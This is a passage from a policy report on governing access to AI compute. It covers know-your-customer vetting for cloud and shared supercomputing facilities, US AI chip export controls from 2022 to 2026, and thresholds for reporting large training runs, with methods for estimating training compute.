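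Next the bank rates the customer's risk. A one-shop bakery gets little further attention, but a company with unexplained funds has to produce more documents and answer more questions, a step banks call enhanced due diligence. Afterwards the bank monitors the account. If the payments don't fit what it knows about the customer, it sends a suspicious-activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury.

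Egan and Heim recount in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people avoided the reports by splitting their money between days and accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. By 2022, American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on complying with financial-crime rules.

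A computing centre can copy most of what banks do, but monitoring is harder. A bank sees the amount, the sender and the recipient of each payment, whereas a cloud provider normally sees only how many chips a customer uses and for how long.

### The American cloud rule

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Hackers were renting American servers for their attacks and moving on before investigators could trace them. Allison and Triolo (2024) report in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that work on the rules stalled early in the Biden administration after companies objected. President Biden revived the work with his AI order of 30 October 2023. In the same order, he told the department to make cloud companies report any foreigner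 who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The result was a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024. It covered rented computers on which customers can run software they choose, which is close to "computational access" in the supercomputer safeguard plans.

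Providers would have collected every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would have had to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using the same 25% ownership test as banks. Each provider could have chosen its own methods, provided they gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and tell the department every year how often verification had failed. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks, and providers would have had 30 days to drop any that did not.

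The proposal exempted foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, so it probably would not have covered a shared facility in Europe, even one run by such a subsidiary.

The proposal also required a provider to report a foreigner's large training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The report had to give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of accelerator and the customer's arrangements for protecting the weights. It also had to list any unauthorised access to the customer's weights in the previous four years. The proposal did not set the size at which a run had to be reported. The department planned to publish the technical conditions separately, and the 2023 order used 10²⁶ operations as a provisional figure.

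Commerce estimated that checking a new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. Its estimate of how many firms would have to do the checks ranged from 25 to 1,837, because it did not know how many companies resold cloud services. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal did not explain what a compliant "risk-based" programme would require, and that it ignored how little some providers can find out about their customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised the department to go ahead with only the identity checks for now. Before requiring reports on training runs, officials would have to decide which models had the "potential capabilities" to help with cyberattacks.

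Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024 and thought complaints unlikely to stop it, but no final rule seems to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, records no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. Trump's own 2021 order still gives the Commerce Department a basis for identity checks, but the department has apparently left the proposal unfinished.

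In November 2026 the department turned to export law instead. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An operator can hardly comply without finding out who owns its large customers, so in practice the rule requires part of a know-your-customer check, including at a shared facility that uses American chips.

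### Closer checks on the largest customers

Egan and Heim proposed their scheme in 2023, shortly before Biden's order. They wanted the US government to concentrate on the few customers who buy enough compute to train a frontier model. They suggested a regularly reviewed threshold, starting at the amount used for the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Lighter checks under the 2021 order could cover everyone else.

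A company approaching the threshold would have to prove its incorporation and name its directors, senior managers and board members. It would also give the full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of key staff and every beneficial owner. The provider would check these details against official registries. It would ask in general terms what the compute was for, and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it. If the customer reached the threshold without passing these checks, the provider would cut off access.

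Some customers would match a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and the provider would have to report them. Egan and Heim suggest several warning signs:

- a place on a US sanctions or export-control list
- funding from an unclear source
- owners or board members with significant ties to a country of concern
- directors or senior managers affiliated with research institutes there
- internet addresses in such a country, or large data transfers to or from it
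- a request for far more compute than leading models normally need

Providers would keep checking after the customer started work, looking for changes in the contract and for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training by a customer who had asked only to run a finished model. They would share information with each other so that a customer could not stay below the threshold by splitting a project between companies. American competition law might restrict such exchanges, so the scheme includes official guidance on what companies may share. Egan and Heim also mention a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing their full lists.

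A unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, with fines for deliberate violations and possibly rewards for whistleblowers. Another suggestion is an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write common standards against money laundering. The task force names countries that fail to apply the standards, and its members then examine customers from those countries more closely.

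A main argument for controlling access to computing, rather than only chips, is that a provider can limit or end access at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after allowing its export. Ending access does not recover a model the customer has already copied, however, so access controls are most useful before a training run starts.

### Who checks the checkers

A provider that earns money from a customer has a reason not to check that customer too closely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) addresses this problem for chip sellers, and its methods would transfer fairly easily to sellers of computing time.

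One proposal is to use enhanced checks for high-risk sales, such as orders that don't match the buyer's business. The seller would collect the buyer's ownership structure, the names of its executives and main shareholders, the intended use and the address where the chips will run. It would screen the names against five US government lists, probably with commercial software that searches company records for hidden links. It would then sign a standard form stating that it had found no warning signs or had resolved any it found, and upload the evidence to a government website.

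An audit would test whether the seller had carried out its identity checks. An accredited auditor would prepare or review the report on each customer, and the government's system would compare the reports with export licences and shipping records to find customers who had received many chips but had no report. Officials would read the high-risk cases themselves. The United States does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

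Avellar and Grunewald rate both the enhanced checks and the audits "Medium" for effectiveness, meaning that each gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated opponent can get round it. They have in mind well-funded organisations linked to a state, firms that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. The ratings are their own judgement, and nobody has tested them. They rate a simpler check, comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business, as "Low", because a front company can choose a business that explains why it needs so much compute.

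At a shared facility, the audit may be more useful than the enhanced check. The members already know most of the institutes that will apply, but they know much less about how carefully the operator or another member has examined them.

### When the customer is a government

A cloud company usually has one customer per contract. At a shared facility, a state may own a share of the computing time and give part of it to a research institute, which assigns it to a team whose members log in from several countries. A facility that checks only the state, the institute, the team or the person logging in learns little about the others.

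The beneficial-owner test works poorly for states and public universities because they have no owners. The 25% rule can fail even for a company. In a start-up with five equal investors, nobody owns more than 20%, which leaves only the vaguer test of substantial control. It would be more useful to ask who pays for the project, who can give the team instructions and who will receive the weights. For a state, the facility would need to know which ministry may commit its share and whether it can pass computing time on to others. For a team, the facility would need an up-to-date list of everyone who can log in or copy the model.

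The 2024 proposal's distinction between domestic and foreign customers also does not work for a shared machine, because every user is foreign to most of its owners. The members could check everyone to the same standard and look mainly at employers and funders. Stricter treatment by nationality would revive the American campus dispute of 1985 and would fall on many people who left their country long ago. Supporters of nationality rules can reply that a government may put pressure on its citizens abroad, especially if they have family at home. That risk is real, but a passport is weak evidence of it, and the November 2026 rule, though strict, is based on where a company has its headquarters.

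### Three ways to divide the vetting

The members could each vet their own users and accept one another's decisions, or set up a central office to vet everyone. They could also combine the two, with each member vetting all its own users and a central office also reviewing large allocations. The table shows how each design might work in its simplest form.

| | National vetting | Central office | Central review of large allocations |
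|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each member, for its own users | All members, through the common budget | Members for routine checks, the common budget for large ones |
| Who can refuse a user | The user's own member state | The office, subject to the governing board | The member state for any user, and the office or board for large allocations |
| If two members disagree | The home state's approval stands while they negotiate | The board decides | Small users keep access, and large runs wait for the board |

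National vetting is closest to the system on CERN's grid. Allison and Triolo suggest something similar for commercial clouds. Developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information on agreed terms, and the cloud company would confirm only that the developer had reported. Allison and Triolo wanted to reassure allies who disliked sending details of their companies' work to Washington. French experts had warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets.

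This is also the best of the three designs for data protection, because passports and security files stay in the user's own country. Its weakness is that the most lenient member sets the standard for everyone. For example, a university in one member state might nominate a researcher who once worked at a military institute elsewhere, and a second member might object. On the grid, the second member's computing centre could ban the researcher from its own machines. On a single shared machine it could not do this, so it would have to persuade the first member or stop recognising all of that member's approvals. Regular audits of each member's vetting, with results published as in banking, would help but would not settle an individual case quickly.

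A central office would treat applicants more consistently and could notice when teams nominated by different members had the same funder. It would also hold personal data on every user, subject to one country's courts. When the Bureau of Industry and Security faced the same concern about European data-protection law in 2024, it replied that the information was either not protected by that law or covered by exemptions. A European court may not accept that answer. The central office could limit the data it holds by deleting the documents after the check and keeping only the decision, its expiry date and a brief record of the evidence.

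EuroHPC's board needs 75% of all votes for some gigafactory decisions. If a shared facility required the same share to admit a disputed user, any member with more than 25% of the votes could keep that user out. That member could instead keep its own user in if the 75% were required to refuse someone. With ten members holding equal votes, three would have to act together to block either decision. Non-proliferation is a reason to require the vote for admission, at least for frontier runs, but a large member could then use security as an excuse to keep out a rival's laboratory.

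The board would also face objections based on secret intelligence, which the objecting member may refuse to show to the applicant's government or to anybody else. One solution would be to let a member suspend an application for a few weeks while a small panel of security-cleared officials from other members examined the evidence. If the member refused to show the panel the evidence, the suspension would lapse.

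Academics have good reason to dislike a central office that reviews every project. Under a profile like the one Egan and Heim suggest, a joint appointment at a foreign institute could count against a scientist, and even a mistaken refusal could damage a career. The 2024 proposal required companies to offer redress to legitimate customers who failed verification. A research facility should also give reasons wherever it can, set a deadline for decisions and let applicants appeal to people who did not make the first decision.

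Limiting central review to large allocations avoids much of this trouble. At Commerce's estimate of $39 each, routine checks on about 12,000 people, as many as use CERN's grid, would cost roughly $470,000 and take two full-time staff a year. Specialists could then spend weeks reviewing a few frontier runs, which would cost very little compared with developing a leading model.

This combination seems the best of the three, provided that size isn't the only reason a request goes to the central office. Some dangerous work needs little compute, so the office should also review requests for the weights of a capable model and projects in a few agreed fields. Under any of the designs, the United States would keep something close to a veto over some companies' access, because members would need its licence to supply them with significant compute on American chips.

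### After the user is in

A user can pass every check honestly and later change purpose or receive new instructions from an employer or government. Avellar and Grunewald describe their enhanced checks as a screen before the sale that cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. The 2024 proposal partly addressed this problem by requiring providers to report a training run within 15 days of discovering that it was larger or more capable than planned. But a large run can take as little as a week on a machine like JUPITER, so the report might arrive after the run had finished.

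A shared facility could instead approve each project for a limited time and set a ceiling on its compute. If a project reached the ceiling, the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, would stop it until someone had reviewed it. A new funder, a new team member with access to the weights or a change in the plans for the model would also require a new check. This would catch growth and changes of personnel, but it would miss a team that changed its training data while staying within its allocation.

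If the operator's staff become suspicious of a customer, they need someone to report to. A bank reports its suspicions to the authorities and is not allowed to tell the customer. At a shared facility, the suspected customer may be a laboratory belonging to a government with a seat on the board, so a report to the whole board would warn it. If reports went only to the host state, the other members would depend on the host, which might be protecting a project of its own. A small standing group from several members could receive the reports and exclude any member whose project was under suspicion. The members would have to agree on this arrangement before the first case, because afterwards the suspected member would have an interest in who received the report.

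## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

A shared facility will probably run on accelerators subject to American export law, however carefully it vets its users. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was also responsible for the supercomputer controls of the 1990s, administers the rules. American policy has changed course at least five times since the bureau first restricted AI chips in October 2022. The latest change, in November 2026, gives the bureau a say over who may use chips already installed abroad.

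### How the law follows a chip

Shipping a chip out of the United States is an export, sending it on to another country is a re-export, and passing it to a new user or use within the same country is an in-country transfer. Any of these can require a licence, so a facility that owns its accelerators may still need US permission to sell them or move them to a partner centre. American officials, quoted by Avellar and Grunewald, say that "the law follows the goods". The bureau can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department and usually an extradition.

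Factories in Taiwan make most advanced accelerators, and many of the chips never enter the United States. The United States controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods that depend on certain American technology, software or factory equipment. The rule applies worldwide for advanced chips, and according to Morrison Foerster the November revision kept that scope. A facility could not easily avoid the rule by buying chips designed in Europe or Korea, because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools.

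The rules sort chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It processes 16-bit numbers half as fast and gets the same score, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different precision. The strictest category starts at 4,800, just below the score of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020.

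In October 2022 a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it passed that mark and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links. A year later the bureau dropped the link test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The new test aimed to stop buyers from linking large numbers of smaller chips, a method that had made the speed limits on supercomputers ineffective by 2000. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, and to companies with headquarters in an arms-embargoed country such as China, wherever they operate.

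### Three tiers of countries, and their withdrawal

In its last days, the Biden administration replaced this list of restricted countries with a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. For the first time, it also controlled the unpublished weights of the most capable models. Eighteen allies could import chips under an exception, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Arms-embargoed countries could get almost none, and other countries could buy small amounts freely and larger amounts within limits.

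The 18 allies included ten of the EU's 27 members. Germany, which hosts JUPITER, was in the top tier, but Czechia and Slovenia, which host the EuroHPC machines Karolina and Vega, were not. The rule therefore divided a jointly owned network between tiers, and the network's owners had no vote on the division.

Companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, and the bureau said it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Pillsbury, a law firm, described companies making "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors whether the press release counted as a rule.

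The Trump administration then relaxed one control on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The text in the Federal Register kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in other countries, so a Chinese firm could have a better chance of getting an H200 for a site in Shanghai than for one in Europe.

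The rules in force in December 2026 come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It formally rescinds the January 2025 system and restores the earlier list of restricted countries. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters can still import chips into these five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments, but a public facility in Brazil would need a licence for the same chips.

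A facility in most of Europe no longer needs a licence to receive its chips, but it must monitor its customers because of the rule's provisions on remote access.

### The validated end-user programme

The most detailed American conditions for a foreign computing site come from the validated end-user programme, which the bureau opened to data centres in October 2024. Under the programme, an operator that the US government has checked in advance can receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe a joint review by the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The host government may have to give assurances, and the operator agrees to site reviews by American officials.

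The January 2025 rule split the programme in two, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. American and certain allied companies could apply for one "universal" authorisation for sites in many countries, and others for a "national" one. The rule also added long guidelines, which were still in the regulations in August 2026. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces them. Their main conditions for an operator are these:

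- It reports any stake that a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country holds in it, apart from very small holdings in listed companies.
- It gives no unescorted access to people who have worked for those countries' governments, armed forces or intelligence services, and looks closely at people who have worked for their companies.
- An accredited outside assessor certifies its security every year.
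- Its server rooms have no windows, and it has either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
- Each February and August it sends the bureau a count of its chips at every site, including any it has lost, broken, moved or resold.
- It keeps records for five years and cooperates with American audits of its books and buildings.

The operator must also keep checking end users and keep logs of use. It is responsible for preventing forbidden uses of the chips, such as work for Chinese military or intelligence bodies. Like the safeguard plans of the 1990s, the guidelines rely on the operator to recognise such work.

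They deal with model weights much better. The operator must keep the weights of a controlled model on devices that no other organisation uses, and must cap the rate at which data can leave through every connection to them. If that rate would let somebody extract the whole model within six months, the connection can offer only a narrow service, such as answering queries or fine-tuning. For a one-terabyte model, the threshold is about 64 kilobytes a second, a tiny fraction of the speed of an ordinary connection. The safeguard plans had not prevented anyone from extracting a model this way.

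The guidelines also required operators to get the bureau's permission before training a controlled model outside the United States and the 18 allies, or renting computing power for that purpose to a company based outside those countries. A validated centre in Slovenia would have needed permission to train a frontier model that it intended to keep private. None of the conditions prevented a developer from publishing a model's weights.

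The November 2026 rule removed the legal category for model weights and most of the other changes made in January 2025, so these guidelines may no longer bind anyone. The simpler 2024 programme probably survives. A few months before the rule, Avellar and Grunewald described the programme's inventory logs and half-yearly reports as existing duties. The guidelines are still a useful draft of rules for a shared facility, and are much more precise than the EU's requirement that gigafactories have "robust" screening.

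A national authorisation depended on an arrangement between the United States and the operator's government that either government could end. Copying this feature for a shared facility would be risky, because a dispute between the United States and the host state could cut off every other member's supply of chips.

### Renting time on a chip

American law treats moving an item or disclosing technology as an export. A customer who runs a program on a distant machine receives neither the machine nor its design, so the bureau advised a company in January 2009 that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules. Hamamoto (2026), in *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count*, points out that the bureau also told providers they need not ask about a customer's nationality. The bureau reaffirmed its position on computing capacity in 2014. That position was nearly the opposite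 of what the Cox committee had argued in 1999 about Chinese scientists who used American supercomputers over the internet.

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia. However, according to the research company Kharon, the bureau warned in May 2025 that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese firm's model was linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese firms obtained by renting. One often-quoted figure is that renting could raise China's access to advanced compute by about 60%. Hamamoto traces it to the bottom of a range whose highest value is more than ten times its lowest.

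He reads Japanese law as having the same gap. Providing computing time alone is not an export, but letting a foreigner use certain controlled programs on the machine can be, even if the foreigner cannot download them. This may be why Osaka University warns that foreign use of its supercomputer "may" need permission.

Congress has tried to close the American gap with the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed a first version in September 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. The House passed a second version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. In early October 2026 that bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

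The bill would let the Commerce Department license remote access as a separate category alongside exports. Hamamoto found that the text covers any "foreign person" whose use of an item could, in the commerce secretary's judgement, pose a serious risk, although speakers in the House said the bill was aimed at China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Almost all users of a multinational facility are foreign to the United States, so the department could in principle require a licence for a French researcher to log in to a machine in Germany. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would only let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

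The November 2026 rule closed part of the gap without new legislation from Congress, though it does not classify renting computing power as an export. It requires a licence for data centres with large Chinese customers if the supplier of the chips knows about those customers. The rule defines "significant" compute as more than 12 million TPP. If a centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs the licence. Centres that already had such customers must get one by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts to consumers are exempt.

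Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or 3% of JUPITER. At the sustained speed assumed for JUPITER earlier, that many chips would take about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is well below what a frontier developer needs. Several sites count as one if they share work and data as a unified whole. A facility spread over several countries would probably count as one site, so its operators would have to add up the computing power used by Chinese customers across all locations. A customer could still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected centres, but it would struggle to train a single large model on them.

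According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule narrows BIS's 2009 position without fully reversing it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and governments planning a shared facility have good reason to ask how BIS will count linked sites.

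The rule is also unusual because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An operator that has spent years building a relationship with the bureau's licensing staff may find that other officials are making the decisions.

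### Catching smugglers

In 2024 the bureau had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff to oversee every kind of dual-use export to every country. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would leave the bureau short of resources, and they blame outdated technology as well as a lack of money.

In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and a senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. They allege that the men showed inspectors dummy servers in place of equipment that had already gone to China, and that one of the men posed as somebody else during the visit. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, counting boxes and reading labels was not enough to detect the smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald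 recommend that inspectors check the identities of the people they meet and test that the equipment works.

They also suggest a cheaper check that needs no visit. The bureau would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or other official post. If a tenth of a facility's chips were missing, a request for 30 would include at least one of the missing chips about 96% of the time. To detect a loss of 1% with similar confidence, the bureau would need to request about 300 chips. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace failed chips. Staff at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of their 1,056 advanced accelerators a year. An owner could still send a convincing fake, so someone would have to examine the chips that arrive.

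Even at a shared facility with staff from several countries, chips are probably at greater risk of diversion before delivery than after installation. They often pass through distributors and small resellers before they reach a data centre, and Nvidia is generally not liable for what a reseller does unless Nvidia knows of a plan to divert them. A facility that bought directly from the manufacturer and recorded every serial number on delivery would avoid most of this risk.

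In the November rule, the bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. All the members of a facility could therefore suffer if the host enforced the rules badly.

### Safeguards or dependence

The United States has also used access to chips to strengthen ties with other governments. According to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026), the European Commission signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chip supply, for the EU on 25 June 2026. EuroHPC opened the gigafactory tender about a month later. Membership does not guarantee easy access to chips. Singapore was among the first countries to sign, in December 2025, but eleven months later the bureau put it on the list of countries that need a licence.

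Early in 2026 the US administration circulated a draft rule that would have tied large chip purchases to foreign investment, but withdrew it in March. An official told Reuters that the rule had never got beyond an early draft, Tom's Hardware reported. The law firm Jenner & Block had predicted in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that new chip restrictions might give the United States leverage in trade talks.

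The quickest use of export law concerned AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes this and related government requests as a licensing system in practice. Because the target was an American company, the episode is only indirect evidence of what Washington could do to a facility in Europe, and chips already installed there would keep working after a dispute began. But the episode shows that the government can apply export law to AI within days, without new legislation, even against a leading American AI company.

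Members of a shared facility have good reasons to want the conditions the United States attaches to chip exports. They need somebody other than the host and the operator to check the inventory and the locks. The United States has a motive to check, and it can impose a serious penalty by refusing the next delivery. The validated end-user guidelines are also already written, while ten governments drafting their own rules might argue for years over staff vetting alone.

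These conditions protect against the dangers that most concern Washington, above all Chinese access, so the host state might break no American chip rule if it secretly used twice its share of the machine to train a model for its own intelligence service. The half-yearly chip counts would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the other members would see them only if somebody chose to share them. The counts would also give commercially useful information to a government whose companies compete with the facility.

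Dependence would be a problem even without the conditions, because the members' facility would quickly fall behind if it could not buy the next generation of chips. Chinese accelerators are a doubtful substitute. According to Kharon's summary of the May 2025 guidance, the bureau presumed that even storing or servicing Huawei's Ascend chips was illegal, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission.

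The members could at least make the safeguards independent of the supplier. If they wrote the rules on staff, inventories and weights into their founding agreement, and sent the reports to every member as well as to Washington, the rules would survive the next change in American policy. The rules on weights disappeared from American law in November, although the danger remained. Before construction, the members could also ask for a written commitment on spare parts and replacements for the chips, and on notice of new conditions. EuroHPC will pay each gigafactory over five years, which is longer than American controls on AI chips have existed. A later administration might not honour such a commitment, but the members would know what they had been promised before they spent the money.

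## Reporting large training runs, 2023 to 2026

Export law covers where chips go and, since November 2026, some of the customers who rent them. Reporting rules cover the size of those customers' training runs. Lawmakers set a threshold in operations, and a developer whose model takes more than that to train has to notify an authority or take extra precautions. Like the MTOPS limits of the 1990s, the threshold is a proxy for a danger that is hard to measure directly.

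### The legal thresholds

Under President Biden's AI order of October 2023, a company had to tell the US government about any model it was training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also had to describe its security measures and say who held the weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The owner of a computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power if it could exceed 10²⁰ operations a second and its machines exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits a second.

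These duties ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order at least showed that such reporting was administratively workable, though nobody tested whether it would work if a developer wanted to hide something.

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold of the laws now in force, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of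 global turnover or €15 million.

California and New York have each passed a law with a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act counts computing used for later fine-tuning and other modifications towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most of them would not apply to a publicly funded laboratory. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Neither law requires developers to announce a training run before it starts.

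| Law | Threshold for a model | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Report runs, security measures and holders of the weights | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
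| New York | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

A developer can dispute the EU's presumption but must prove its case. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of official guidelines, the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and other factors that affect its capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as a systemic risk from the moment it met the legal conditions.

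Some of the work at a shared facility could fall outside the Act, which exempts models developed solely for scientific research and AI systems used only for defence or national security. However, Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that their developers never release. The members of a facility would do better to put a reporting duty in their own access rules than to rely on a law whose exemptions apply to so many of their users.

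### Pressure to raise the EU threshold

The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations when only the most advanced models came near it. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times that much computation. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months.

France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, MLex reported in 2025, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends 10²⁶, with a review twice a year. It proposes that regulators concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because each evaluation requires scarce experts and the number of models above 10²⁵ could reach the hundreds.

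The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but has not done so. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. The EU amended the Act in July, but *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions no change to the threshold. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on rules for running models, still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

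The case for a 10²⁶ threshold depends heavily on the regulator's workload. A shared facility that hosts only a few large runs a year could examine all of them, so it would have little reason to raise its own threshold if the EU did.

### Counting the operations

An operator can estimate the size of a run without looking at the model, using this formula:

compute = peak rate × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

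The peak rate comes from the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that rate the run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models.

A site with 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers), has a total peak rate of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the figure in the old US rule for clusters. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run on the whole site would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2.9 days and 10²⁶ in about 29 days. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.9 days at 60% utilisation and 5.8 days at 20%.

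The EU's large gigafactories must eventually have at least this many chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposed international agreements, two of which would ban clusters faster than 10²⁰ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s respectively. JUPITER, with about 24,000 chips, would already exceed the lower of these limits.

The time needed to reach a compute threshold depends a good deal on the assumptions. JUPITER would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at the rate used here. The earlier estimate of a week used the machine's higher advertised AI speed. Heim and colleagues illustrate the 10²⁶ threshold with about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for those figures. Such a cluster would cross the threshold after about 57 days.

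A developer can also check the total from the model's design. Training takes about six operations per parameter (or weight) for each token (a word or part of a word). About two of these process the token, and the other four work out how the parameters should change. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more.

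Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates. The two methods give similar results when all the data are available, and usually differ by no more than a factor of two when someone has to guess some of the figures. A larger gap would therefore be a reason to ask questions. A developer could still falsify both sets of figures, but it would have to invent a model design and a dataset to match the chip records.

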